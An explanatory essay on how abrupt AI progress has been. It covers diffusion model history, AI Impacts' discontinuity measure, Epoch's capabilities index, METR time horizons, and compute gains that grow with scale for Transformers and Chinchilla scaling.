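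This reply works less well for the Transformer than for the car. By early 2017 the best translation systems already used attention, so anyone following them would have seen the most important ingredient. Convolutional systems such as ConvS2S had also shown that translation could work without recurrence. It was easier to miss that attention could replace both recurrence and convolution, because the main hint of that came from a much simpler task. It seems fair to say that the Transformer's ingredients arrived in several steps and that relying on attention alone was a larger one. The switch from phrase-based to neural translation between 2014 and 2016 is a better example of a leap, because the new systems came from a different line of research and overtook the old ones within a few years.

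### How diffusion works

A diffusion model learns to generate images by learning to remove noise. The forward process takes a training image x₀ and adds a little random noise at each of T steps:

q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁) = N(xₜ; √(1 − βₜ) xₜ₋₁, βₜI)

This means that each step shrinks the image by a factor of √(1 − βₜ) and adds Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with variance βₜ, independently for every pixel. There is nothing to learn in this direction. Because Gaussian noise added to Gaussian noise is still Gaussian, a program can also jump straight to any step:

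xₜ = √ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε

Here ε is random noise with variance 1, and ᾱₜ is the product of the factors (1 − β) up to step t. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, used 1,000 steps, with β rising evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. A pixel that starts at 0.8 on a scale from −1 to 1 becomes 0.58 + 0.69ε after 250 steps, so the original is still fairly visible. After 500 steps it is 0.22 + 0.96ε, and after 1,000 it is almost pure noise.

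To train the network, a program picks a random image, a random step and some random noise, mixes the image and the noise, and has the network estimate the noise. The simplified training loss is the average squared error of that estimate:

L = E[‖ε − ε_θ(√ᾱₜ x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) ε, t)‖²]

where ε_θ is the network's estimate and E stands for the average over images, steps and noise. If the noise in the example pixel at step 250 was 0.5, the network sees a value of about 0.92. An estimate of 0.4 would cost it (0.5 − 0.4)² = 0.01 for that pixel.

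To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and works backwards. At each step it runs the network, subtracts a fraction of the estimated noise, rescales the result and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise. With 1,000 steps, a single image takes 1,000 runs of the network.

### From the first diffusion models to public image generators

Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues' original diffusion model worked, but it gave outsiders little reason to switch. On MNIST, a set of small handwritten digits, it scored 317 bits on a likelihood measure where higher is better, while an adversarial network scored 325. It set a record on artificial images of overlapping circles, but few people outside the field cared about such images.

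Later work mostly used the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which dates from 2017. It measures how far apart a set of real images and a set of generated ones are in an image classifier's internal representation. A lower score is better, and a model can score badly because its images look wrong or because they lack variety.

*Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019), by Yang Song and Stefano Ermon, took another approach, called score matching. Their network learned which small changes to a noisy image would make it more like the training data. They trained it at ten levels of noise and generated images by following its directions in 1,000 steps, from the noisiest level to the cleanest. On CIFAR-10, a set of photographs 32 pixels wide, the method had an FID of 25.32, somewhat worse than the 21.7 of a leading adversarial network, but it set a record on an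 older quality measure. Song and Ermon described the 2015 method as "not very scalable", because it needed thousands of tiny steps during training.

Ho and colleagues brought the two lines together in June 2020. They showed that training a network to predict noise in a diffusion model is equivalent to a form of score matching, and they reached an FID of 3.17 on CIFAR-10. As far as they knew, nobody had shown before that diffusion models could produce high-quality samples. Much of the improvement came from the training loss. The same kind of noise-predicting model had an FID of 13.51 with the theoretically stricter loss, which gives more weight to removing barely visible noise. Their network also borrowed from other entries on the two lists. It was mainly convolutional but included self-attention and the Transformer's position markers.

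Diffusion models took another year to succeed on larger images. In *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis*, Dhariwal and Nichol (2021) compared their models with BigGAN-deep, the leading adversarial network, on ImageNet photographs. Their model outperformed BigGAN-deep at 128 by 128 pixels, with an FID of 2.97 against 6.02, and at 256 by 256, with 4.59 against 6.95. The result at the larger size depended on guidance, in which a separate classifier steers each denoising step towards the desired category. Without guidance, the diffusion model's FID was 10.94, worse than BigGAN-deep's. Guidance made the images more convincing but less varied, although they were still more varied than BigGAN-deep's.

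| Date | Stage | Benchmark | Diffusion or score matching | Adversarial network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2015 | Original diffusion model | MNIST, likelihood (higher is better) | 317 bits | 325 bits |
| July 2019 | Score matching | CIFAR-10, FID | 25.32 | 21.7 |
| June 2020 | Simplified loss | CIFAR-10, FID | 3.17 | 3.26 |
| May 2021 | Guidance and a better network | ImageNet 256 × 256, FID | 4.59 | 6.95 |

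The CIFAR-10 comparisons use models that do not receive category labels. With labels, the best adversarial network in 2020 had an FID of 2.67, so the lead that year was narrow and depended on which models were compared.

Computing time was the main remaining obstacle. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, by Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), reported that the most powerful diffusion models took between 150 and 1,000 days to train on a single V100 chip. Generating 50,000 images took about five days on one A100 chip, or nearly nine seconds per image. Rombach and colleagues compressed each image first, ran diffusion on the compressed version and decompressed the result. Shrinking the height and width by a factor of eight, for example, leaves one sixty-fourth as many positions to process. They also let users steer the model with text, using the same attention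 formula as the Transformer, with queries from the image and keys and values from the text.

Several image generators reached the public in 2022. OpenAI announced DALL·E 2 in April, Midjourney opened to the public in July, and Stable Diffusion, which is based on latent diffusion, came out in August with weights that anyone could download. The number of people using these products is better evidence of their success than an FID score.

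### Choosing the dates

| Design and field | Idea | First convincing result | Dominance or wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, translation | September 2014 | 2014–2015 | 2016 |
| Transformer, language | June 2017 | June 2017 | 2018–2020 |
| Diffusion, images | March 2015 | June 2020 | 2022 |

The Transformer's idea and its first convincing result have the same date because the paper that introduced it also set a record on a task many people cared about. The date of its dominance depends on the standard. BERT and its relatives came to dominate benchmarks of language understanding soon after October 2018, but GPT-3 in 2020 is a better marker for frontier models. If the Transformer is seen as the end of a line of work that began with attention, the idea could be dated to 2014, which would lengthen the wait for GPT-3 from three years to six.

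Diffusion produced a convincing result in 2020 if small images count, and otherwise in 2021. Someone who sees score matching as the more important ancestor could date the idea to 2019 instead of 2015, which would shorten the wait for public products from seven years to three. The date of diffusion's dominance is more certain, because as late as December 2021 Rombach and colleagues described high-resolution generation of complex scenes as dominated by large models that build an image piece by piece, many of them Transformers.

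### Where they stand in 2026

Attention and the Transformer remain the basis of leading language models, though developers have changed many of the details. Diffusion remains a standard way to generate images, and many newer image and video generators use a Transformer as the denoising network. Diffusion also needs far fewer steps than it once did. *Unified Directly Denoising for Both Variance Preserving and Variance Exploding Diffusion Models* (2024) lists a later design with an FID of 2.04 on CIFAR-10 after 35 runs of the network. Researchers still use the 2020 recipe as a reference point. *Flicker-DDPM* (2026) changes the kind of noise and reports a better FID in 150 steps than that recipe achieves in 500.

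Diffusion has made less progress with text. Words are discrete, so there is no obvious equivalent of adding a little noise to a pixel. One option is to run diffusion on continuous vectors that represent the text, as in *Latent Diffusion for Language Generation* (2022). Another is to hide or replace words at random and train a network to restore them. In May 2025 Google showed an experimental text diffusion model, Gemini Diffusion, but the leading language models still mostly generate text one token at a time.

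*Beyond Single Tokens* (2026) tested discrete diffusion on images, treating each pixel value as a word. Its two standard models had FIDs of 6.4 and 7.5 on CIFAR-10 after 1,024 steps, well behind ordinary diffusion, but a compressed version of one of them reached 3.5 in 64 steps. Images are only an indirect test of how well the method would work for text. Diffusion could also take over text generation without displacing the Transformer, because the network that restores the missing words can be a Transformer.

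## Measuring how large a jump was

A breakthrough's discontinuity is how far it moved performance, measured in the years the same gain would have taken at the past rate of progress. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, applied this measure to dozens of technologies to help judge whether AI progress is likely to be abrupt.

### How to size a jump

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure. A researcher picks a measure, collects the record values over time, and works out the average yearly progress over some earlier stretch that looks like a steady trend. Dividing a new record's improvement by that rate converts it into years, and the researcher then subtracts the time that actually passed:

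discontinuity = (new record − previous record) / past yearly rate − years since the previous record

If we didn't subtract the expected progress, a long gap in the records would look like a jump. When a century passes without a new record and the next one is better by exactly a century of progress at the previous rate, the discontinuity is zero.

Suppose the lowest error rate on an image benchmark was 60% in 2016 and fell by 4 points a year to 48% in 2019. In 2020 a new architecture cuts it to 24%. At the earlier rate, that 24-point drop would have taken six years. It took one, so the discontinuity is five years.

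It would be just as reasonable to measure progress by the logarithm of the error rate, which treats every halving as equal, or by 1 divided by the error rate. Each measure gives a different jump size for the same results.

| Measure | Past yearly rate | Improvement in 2020 | Discontinuity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 4 points | 24 points | 24 / 4 − 1 = 5 years |
| Logarithm (base 2) of the error rate | 0.107 | 1 | 1 / 0.107 − 1 = 8.3 years |
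| 1 / error rate | 0.00139 | 0.0208 | 0.0208 / 0.00139 − 1 = 14 years |

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the choice of trend line. Suppose an older result turns up, an error rate of 68% in 2009. Average progress from 2009 to 2019 would then be only 2 points a year, so on the plain error rate the discontinuity would grow from 5 years to 11. Choosing between the long trend and the recent one is a judgement call. AI Impacts generally assumes a straight line or an exponential curve, and starts a new trend once progress seems to have settled at a faster rate.

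These choices can greatly change the measured size of a jump. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) includes the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the 1850s. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic trend, which curves upwards more steeply.

### What AI Impacts found

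AI Impacts calls a discontinuity moderate if it is between 10 and 100 years, and large if it is at least 100. It calls one robust if a researcher judged that the earlier trend was clear and the new record plainly departed from it. The investigation covered 37 or 38 technological trends (AI Impacts has given both figures) and found ten events that produced a large, robust discontinuity:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in about 2650 BC
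- the *Great Eastern*
- the transatlantic telegraph cables of 1858 and 1866, which count as two events
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918 that fired shells to record heights
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, in 1919
- the George Washington Bridge, in 1931
- nuclear weapons, in 1945
- the first intercontinental ballistic missile, in 1957
- a material found in 1987 that superconducts at over 90 kelvin

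Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower, produced robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. The project's other totals are much higher, mainly because they include jumps above trends that were too noisy or sparse to extrapolate with confidence.

| What is counted | All | Robust only |
|---|---|---|
| Events that produced a discontinuity of at least 10 years | 63 | 15 |
| Events that produced one of at least 100 years | 29 | 10 |
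| Discontinuities of at least 10 years | 88 | 20 |
| Discontinuities of at least 100 years | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with a discontinuity of at least 10 years, out of 38 | 20 | 16 |
| Trends with one of at least 100 years, out of 38 | 15 | 12 |

There are more discontinuities than events because one event can affect several trends. The 1919 flight, for example, set one speed record for carrying passengers across the Atlantic and another for carrying weapons.

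In the table, 12 of 38 trends (32%) had a large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts treats this as a loose upper bound on how common they are in similar trends, because it drew its cases from around ninety suggestions people had sent in of technologies that might have advanced abruptly, and pursued the ones with usable data. The bound is loose partly because the researchers studied some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps outside it. The average rate was about one large, robust discontinuity per trend per thousand years, but these jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in the average trend.

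The type of measure also seems to matter. Trends in a single feature of a product, such as the size of ships, averaged 4.6 discontinuities. Trends closer to a product's main purpose, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, averaged 0.3, none of them large. Most AI benchmarks are arguably closer to the cotton measure, which would suggest fewer jumps, but the study included only six trends of that type. One of the study's few AI trends, the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018, had no discontinuity of more than ten years.

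Some of the largest jumps came from technologies that had been improving gradually. Aeroplanes got faster every few years after 1903, but they could not affect the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they had the range to cross it. By the time they did, in 1919, they were about four times as fast as the best liners. The jump in the record equalled over 300 years of progress at the earlier rate, yet anyone following the speed and range of aeroplanes could have seen it coming. The size of a discontinuity is therefore a poor guide to how much warning there was.

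### AlexNet's jump on ImageNet

The only architectural breakthrough in the investigation is convolution, represented by AlexNet's win in the 2012 ImageNet contest. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the discontinuity at 3 years when measured by the error rate, 4 years by its logarithm and 6 years by 1 divided by the error rate, all below AI Impacts' ten-year threshold.

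The lowest error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 25.8% in 2011, an improvement of 2.4 points in a year. AlexNet reached 16.4% a year later, a further drop of 9.4 points, which would have taken 3.9 years at the earlier rate. Using the 15.3% that AlexNet achieved with extra training data would change the three estimates to about 3, 5 and 7 years.

The main weakness is that the past trend consists of a single year's change. If the best entry in 2011 had scored 27.0% instead of 25.8%, AlexNet's result would have counted as about 8 years early on the plain error rate and over 10 on the logarithm. The contest data support the claim that AlexNet was several years early, but they are too sparse to establish much more.

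### An estimate from a broader sample

AI Impacts selected its cases because they seemed abrupt, so its sample can't be used to estimate how common discontinuities are in general. The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, which was presumably compiled without discontinuities in mind. After reading briefly about each technology, he judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the 50, or 24%, seemed to have had a big one.

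Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would pass AI Impacts' test for a large, robust discontinuity, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. Leaving out printing, technologies with a big discontinuity took an average of 88 years to reach their first one, counted from 1750 or from the technology's beginning, whichever was later. This suggests a yearly chance of roughly 1% for a technology that will have one at some point. For AI, Sempere raised the overall chance of a large, robust discontinuity to 30% and the yearly chance to 2%, but said these adjustments did not follow from any principled method.

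An AI Impacts researcher checked the guess of one third against eight technologies that both studies had covered. Sempere had rated seven of them as plausibly having a big discontinuity, and AI Impacts had found large, robust ones in three. Three in seven is more than a third, so on this evidence 8% is slightly too low. But the researcher pointed out that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. A broad field may well contain a discontinuity even if discontinuities are rare, so the rate for a single technology could be much lower. Sempere replied that eight cases are too few to settle much, and that the share with big discontinuities was 24% for both broad and narrow entries.

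Another critic thought the distinction was nearly useless for judging risk, because with enough hindsight someone can nearly always find a number that rose smoothly before an event. The critic cared instead about whether the event shocked the people who had to respond, as the arrival of large foreign ships shocked Tokugawa Japan. Sempere answered that the study had not involved a search for smooth measures, and that 24% would be an underestimate if it had. This is a good defence of the count, but the critic still has a point about its use, since a trend that only a few specialists follow gives no warning to anyone else.

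Commenters also disagreed about GPT-3, which Sempere had suggested might be a discontinuity. One argued that OpenAI had spent more on a larger model and got roughly the improvement it expected, so any jump was in spending. Another replied that the record is what counts, whatever the cause, and that GPT-3 could have been abrupt in some important ability even if its perplexity was on trend. The second commenter seems right if the goal is to forecast AI's abilities. But the cause matters a lot when forecasting architectural breakthroughs, because a jump that comes from spending is no evidence that better designs arrive suddenly.

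### From single benchmarks to an index

Machine learning benchmarks often have short histories, as ImageNet did before AlexNet. The leading models tend to get nearly everything right within a few years, which leaves little time to establish a trend. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, addresses this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores from many benchmarks into one scale.

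The approach resembles how exam boards compare students who took different papers. For a similar index of mathematics benchmarks, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) gives the chance that a model answers a question correctly as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). With a = 1, a model has a 50% chance if its ability equals the question's difficulty and an 88% chance if its ability is two units higher. Fitting all the results together puts models on a common scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

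The essay *General capability* objects that the distances on such a scale depend on modelling assumptions, much as they do for IQ. A rise from 130 to 140 may not be the same improvement as one from 140 to 150. An apparent acceleration could therefore come partly from the scale, just as the size of the jump in the invented example depended on how one measured the error.

### Telling a jump from a steeper slope

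A new technique can raise performance once, make later progress faster, or do both. If a score rises along the line y = a + bt until time t₀, the line afterwards can be written as

y = a + bt + J + c(t − t₀)

where J is the jump and c is the change in slope. Dividing J by b gives the size of the jump in years of past progress. A jump stays the same size if nothing else happens, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the lead over the old trend.

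Epoch AI first looked for a change in the ECI using data from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the top score rose by 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. The analysis required the two fitted lines to meet, which sets J to zero, so it could not have found a jump.

Epoch AI dropped that requirement in April 2026 and compared how well eight types of curve predicted later results. On three of four measures, the best was a pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models. Reasoning models are language models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. The first ones, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September 2024. They brought both a jump and a trend two to three times as steep.

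In a later update with data from September 2026, Epoch AI puts the slopes at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. On 12 September 2024, the fitted line for reasoning models was at 137.3 and the line for other models was at 132.6. This jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the rate for other models, which is 6.4 points a year before rounding.

AI Impacts' rule gives a larger figure. The top score rose from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 130.0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, or 3.0 points a year. Twelve weeks later o1-mini scored 136.6, a gain that would have taken 2.2 years at that rate. Subtracting the twelve weeks leaves a discontinuity of about two years. Given the uncertainty in o1-mini's score alone, the discontinuity could be anywhere from about nine months to two and a half years.

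By June 2026 the line for reasoning models had reached 162.0, while the older line would have reached about 143.7 if it had continued. The jump accounts for less than 5 points of that 18-point difference, and the steeper slope accounts for the rest.

The separate lines also help explain why the first analysis put the change in April 2024, five months before any reasoning model was available. The two lines cross in February 2024 if extended backwards. A fit that requires them to meet tends to place the bend near that crossing, which dates the change too early.

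The three measures that sped up concentrate on mathematics and programming, where a computer can easily check answers, so it is unclear how far these results apply to other kinds of work. The fourth, based on a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, possibly because WeirdML allows only five attempts and no outside tools, or because there was only about a year of data from before reasoning models. Developers were also using more reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more computation for each answer at the time. These are not changes of architecture, so they show only indirectly how a new architecture might affect the trend.

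### Time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a scale with more natural units. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures the length of a task by how long it takes a human expert, and defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task the model is predicted to complete half the time. A model with a one-hour horizon is expected to succeed on about half of the software tasks that take an expert an hour.

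METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2024 was 89 days. At that rate the horizon grows about 17-fold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the older rate.

Progress can speed up this much without a dramatic jump. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the doubling time had fallen from about 185 days in 2024 to around 135 in 2025. It reported no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly scaled up reinforcement learning and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

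AI Impacts' ten-year threshold is nearly impossible to reach on a trend this steep. With a doubling time of seven months, ten years of progress multiplies the horizon by about 145,000. A model that handles one-hour tasks would have to jump straight to tasks that take a person about 70 working years. With a doubling time of 89 days, the factor is about two trillion. The lack of ten-year discontinuities in recent AI is therefore weak evidence that progress is smooth. At this pace, even a jump of one or two years would be a serious surprise.

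Doubling times need careful comparison because a change in METR's tasks can look like a change in the pace of progress. The 89-day figure comes from a task set that METR introduced in January 2026. With the previous set, the estimate for the period since 2024 was 109 days. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

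Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal improvements in a model either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI models on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The early reasoning model o1-preview was near the top of this range, with a horizon of about 22 minutes in the data Epoch AI used. Some of the growth in horizons up to that point may have reflected the similar difficulty of the tasks more than improvement in the models.

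The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects all models alike shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. A jump is harder to measure than the trend because it can depend on the scores of one or two models.

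A dispute from November 2026 shows how hard it can be to tell a jump from a faster trend in new data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay redrew METR's graph and argued that the scores also fit a substantial jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration is harder to rule out. The two readings lead to different forecasts, because a one-off gain from Mythos would not repeat every year.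 Outsiders have little chance of settling the dispute, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

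## Gains that grow with computing power

Researchers also measure a breakthrough by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute the old method would need to match the new one. If an LSTM needs 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP of training to predict text as well as a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ FLOP, the Transformer's gain is 6. The Transformer's gain seems to grow with the size of the training run, although forecasters have usually treated each invention's gain as fixed. An architecture that looks like a decent improvement in a small experiment can therefore be an enormous one in the largest training runs.

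### The missing efficiency gains

The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They set out to explain an earlier estimate that better algorithms made the training of language models about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. That estimate came from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical analysis of published results, which put the Transformer's own gain at only 7.2, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.3 to 45.7. (Gundlach and colleagues quote a higher figure, 60, from the same work.)

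They began with ablations, experiments that replace one part of a model with an older equivalent and measure how much worse the model performs. Using a small Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they worked out how much extra compute each older version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. Loss is the logarithm of perplexity, and lower is better.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Newer activation function (SwiGLU instead of GeLU) | 1.17 |
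| Rotary position markers instead of sines and cosines | 1.44 |
| Newer schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |
| Rescaling values before each sub-layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| Adam optimiser instead of plain gradient descent | 1.87 |

Even these modest gains overstate the total when multiplied together. Their product implies that a "retro" Transformer, with four newer features reversed at once, should need 3.43 times the compute of a modern one, but it needed only 1.33 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the original Model T.

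Going from an LSTM to a modern Transformer gave a 6.28-fold gain in total. Other researchers' results suggested further factors of 2 for mixture-of-experts layers, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Together these multiply to about 60, which leaves a factor of more than 350 unexplained.

### How two power laws drift apart

Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, from 1.6 million parameters up to 11 million for the LSTM and 29 million for the Transformer. They fitted the best results for each design with a power law:

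L = E + a · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is training compute, and E, set at 1.9, is a floor that the loss can't get below with any amount of compute. The scaling exponent α determines how quickly the rest of the loss shrinks as compute grows. A later version of the paper gives exponents of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM.

The small difference in exponents makes the compute gap between the two architectures widen as the loss falls. To reduce the loss from 5.3 to 4.4, the part above the floor has to fall from 3.4 to 2.5, or by a factor of 1.36. This takes 1.36^(1/0.093), or about 27 times as much compute, with the Transformer and 1.36^(1/0.067), or about 98 times as much, with the LSTM. The gap therefore widens by a factor of 3.6. In the original experiments it widened slightly more over the same range, from 6.28 to 26, a factor of about 4.1.

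Setting the two curves equal gives the general rule. If C is the LSTM's compute, the gain is

f(C) = k · C^p, with p = 1 − α_LSTM / α_Transformer

With the exponents above, p is 0.28. If the exponents were equal, p would be zero and the gain would be the same at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues found roughly this when they compared the modern Transformer with the retro one, and Adam with plain gradient descent. Of the changes they tested by experiment, only the switch from LSTM to Transformer clearly changed the slope.

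The same rule makes it possible to estimate the gain at other scales. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an assessment by a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the original paper's gains as about 6 at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 at 10¹⁷. A hundredfold increase in compute multiplied the gain by 28/6 = 4.67, so

p = log(4.67) / log(100) ≈ 0.33

The smaller Transformer of 2017 used about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is 3,000 times the starting value. The gain at that level of compute would be about 6 × 3,000^0.33, or nearly 90. The paper gives 91 for 2017. This agreement shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but it doesn't confirm the figure, because both numbers are extrapolated to 30 times the larger of the two compute values used here.

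### The Kaplan-to-Chinchilla correction

The second gain that depends on scale comes from how developers divide compute between model size and training data, not from architecture. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data, so with a fixed amount of compute, a larger model means less data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that the two should grow in step, so that a developer with 100 times the compute should use 10 times the parameters and 10 times the data. Developers call this Chinchilla scaling, after the model that demonstrated it. Researchers later traced the 2020 recommendation to several causes, including the small size of the models in Kaplan's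 experiments.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from this correction instead of measuring it. The two recipes perform about equally well near 10²⁰ FLOP and diverge as compute increases. The calculated gain is a factor of 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and nearly 10 at 2 × 10²³ FLOP.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that this explains why the mistake lasted two years. The mistake made little difference until training runs became very large, and finding it required a series of expensive runs. Chinchilla scaling belongs on neither list of architectural breakthroughs, but it would be hard to distinguish from one in a graph of efficiency over time.

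### Adding up the gains

The two scale-dependent gains account for most of the missing efficiency. In the original version, the total gain for 2023 is about 6,930-fold, the product of 725 for the switch from LSTMs to Transformers trained in Kaplan's way, 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else. The later version has a smaller total.

| Figure | November 2025 version | Later version |
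|---|---|---|
| Modern Transformer over LSTM at a loss of 5.3 | 6.28 | 7.9 |
| Transformer over LSTM, extrapolated to 2017 | 91 | 77 |
| Kaplan-style Transformer over LSTM in 2023 | 725 | 352 |
| Chinchilla correction in 2023 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Total gain, 2012 to 2023 | 6,930 | 3,360 |
| Scale-dependent share of the total | 89% | 88% |

The share uses logarithms because the gains multiply. If one invention gave a factor of 10 and another a factor of 1,000, the first would account for a quarter of the total.

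The revision raised the gain in small models by a quarter and halved the gain at the 2023 frontier. The scale-dependent share hardly changed, so the main conclusion is more robust than any of the large multipliers. The abstract that Gundlach and colleagues prepared for ICML, a leading machine learning conference, still uses the first version's total of 6,930. The 22,000 figure is about 3 times that total and 6.5 times the revised one.

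Gundlach and colleagues took the "frontier" in these calculations from a trend line for notable AI models, which puts it at 2 × 10²³ FLOP in 2025. The largest training runs had probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP by then, more than 500 times as much.

### When more compute looks like a stream of inventions

The Transformer's gain over an LSTM can keep growing for years after developers adopt it, even if they change only the amount of compute. Gundlach and colleagues use a growth rate of 4.2-fold a year for the compute in frontier training runs. If the gain grows with the 0.33 power of compute, it rises by a factor of 4.2^0.33, or about 1.6, every year. Their paper gives growth of 63% a year for a series of modern Transformers with mixture-of-experts layers. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the same series shows a constant twofold gain.

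Someone who used the LSTM as a baseline would see algorithms appear to improve every year, and might conclude that researchers were making discoveries steadily. Byrnes thinks this mostly explains the widely quoted estimate that the compute needed for a given result halves every eight months. He guesses that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning algorithms have improved training efficiency less than tenfold since 2018, or by about 30% a year.

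Standard statistical methods have trouble distinguishing gains that grow with compute from gains that don't, because they usually assume that a new algorithm helps equally at every scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) makes this assumption but notes that progress could instead change the slope of performance against compute. Checking this would require comparing old and new models at several fixed compute budgets.

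In the original paper, the total gain is 155-fold when compute is held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold for models that kept up with the 2025 frontier. Forethought spreads both gains over 2017 to 2025 and gets doubling times of 13 months at fixed compute and 7 months at the frontier. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, spreads the 155-fold gain over 2012 to 2023 instead, which gives 1.58-fold a year and a doubling time of about 18 months.

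The follow-up also compares this rate with a contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as quickly as possible, using the same data. Efficiency in the contest improved about 1.61-fold a year. Gundlach calls the match suspiciously close, but it is weaker for 2019 to 2023, the years the two studies share. For that period, the paper predicts a 2.85-fold gain, while the contest implies a 6.77-fold gain. Some tricks in the contest work only at that model size, but Gundlach thinks the paper probably missed some real innovations too.

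A smooth rise in efficiency is poor evidence that breakthroughs happen often. It could come from a long series of inventions, but also from a single invention whose advantage grows with computing power, followed by years of spending on larger amounts of it.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the gains may also favour large models because researchers were scaling up and so developed algorithms suited to large runs. If compute stopped growing, they might look for algorithms that make better use of small runs. If this explanation is right, the historical pattern partly reflects what researchers were looking for, and is weaker evidence of what they could have found.

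### Spotting a steeper slope early

A new architecture that will eventually reduce the compute needed by a factor of 1,000 may save very little when first tested, or even need more compute than existing designs. Suppose a design needs twice the compute of the leading one at 10¹⁵ FLOP, but its relative efficiency grows in proportion to the cube root of compute. A researcher who compared the two only at 10¹⁵ FLOP would reject the new design, even though it breaks even at 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP and is ahead by a factor of about 230 at 10²³ FLOP.

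The Transformer's advantage was easier to spot than this. Even the retro version beat the LSTM by 4.69 at the smallest scale, much more than any single improvement in the ablations. But Gundlach and colleagues found that reported gains were significantly larger in the papers introducing a technique than in later comparisons, so a claimed gain of 5 would not necessarily have stood out.

The slope is a better early sign than the gain at one size. A researcher can train the old and new designs at several small sizes, plot the reducible loss (the part above the floor) against compute on logarithmic scales, and check whether the lines diverge. The experiments with LSTMs and Transformers showed a clear difference in slope using very little compute by the standards of frontier training.

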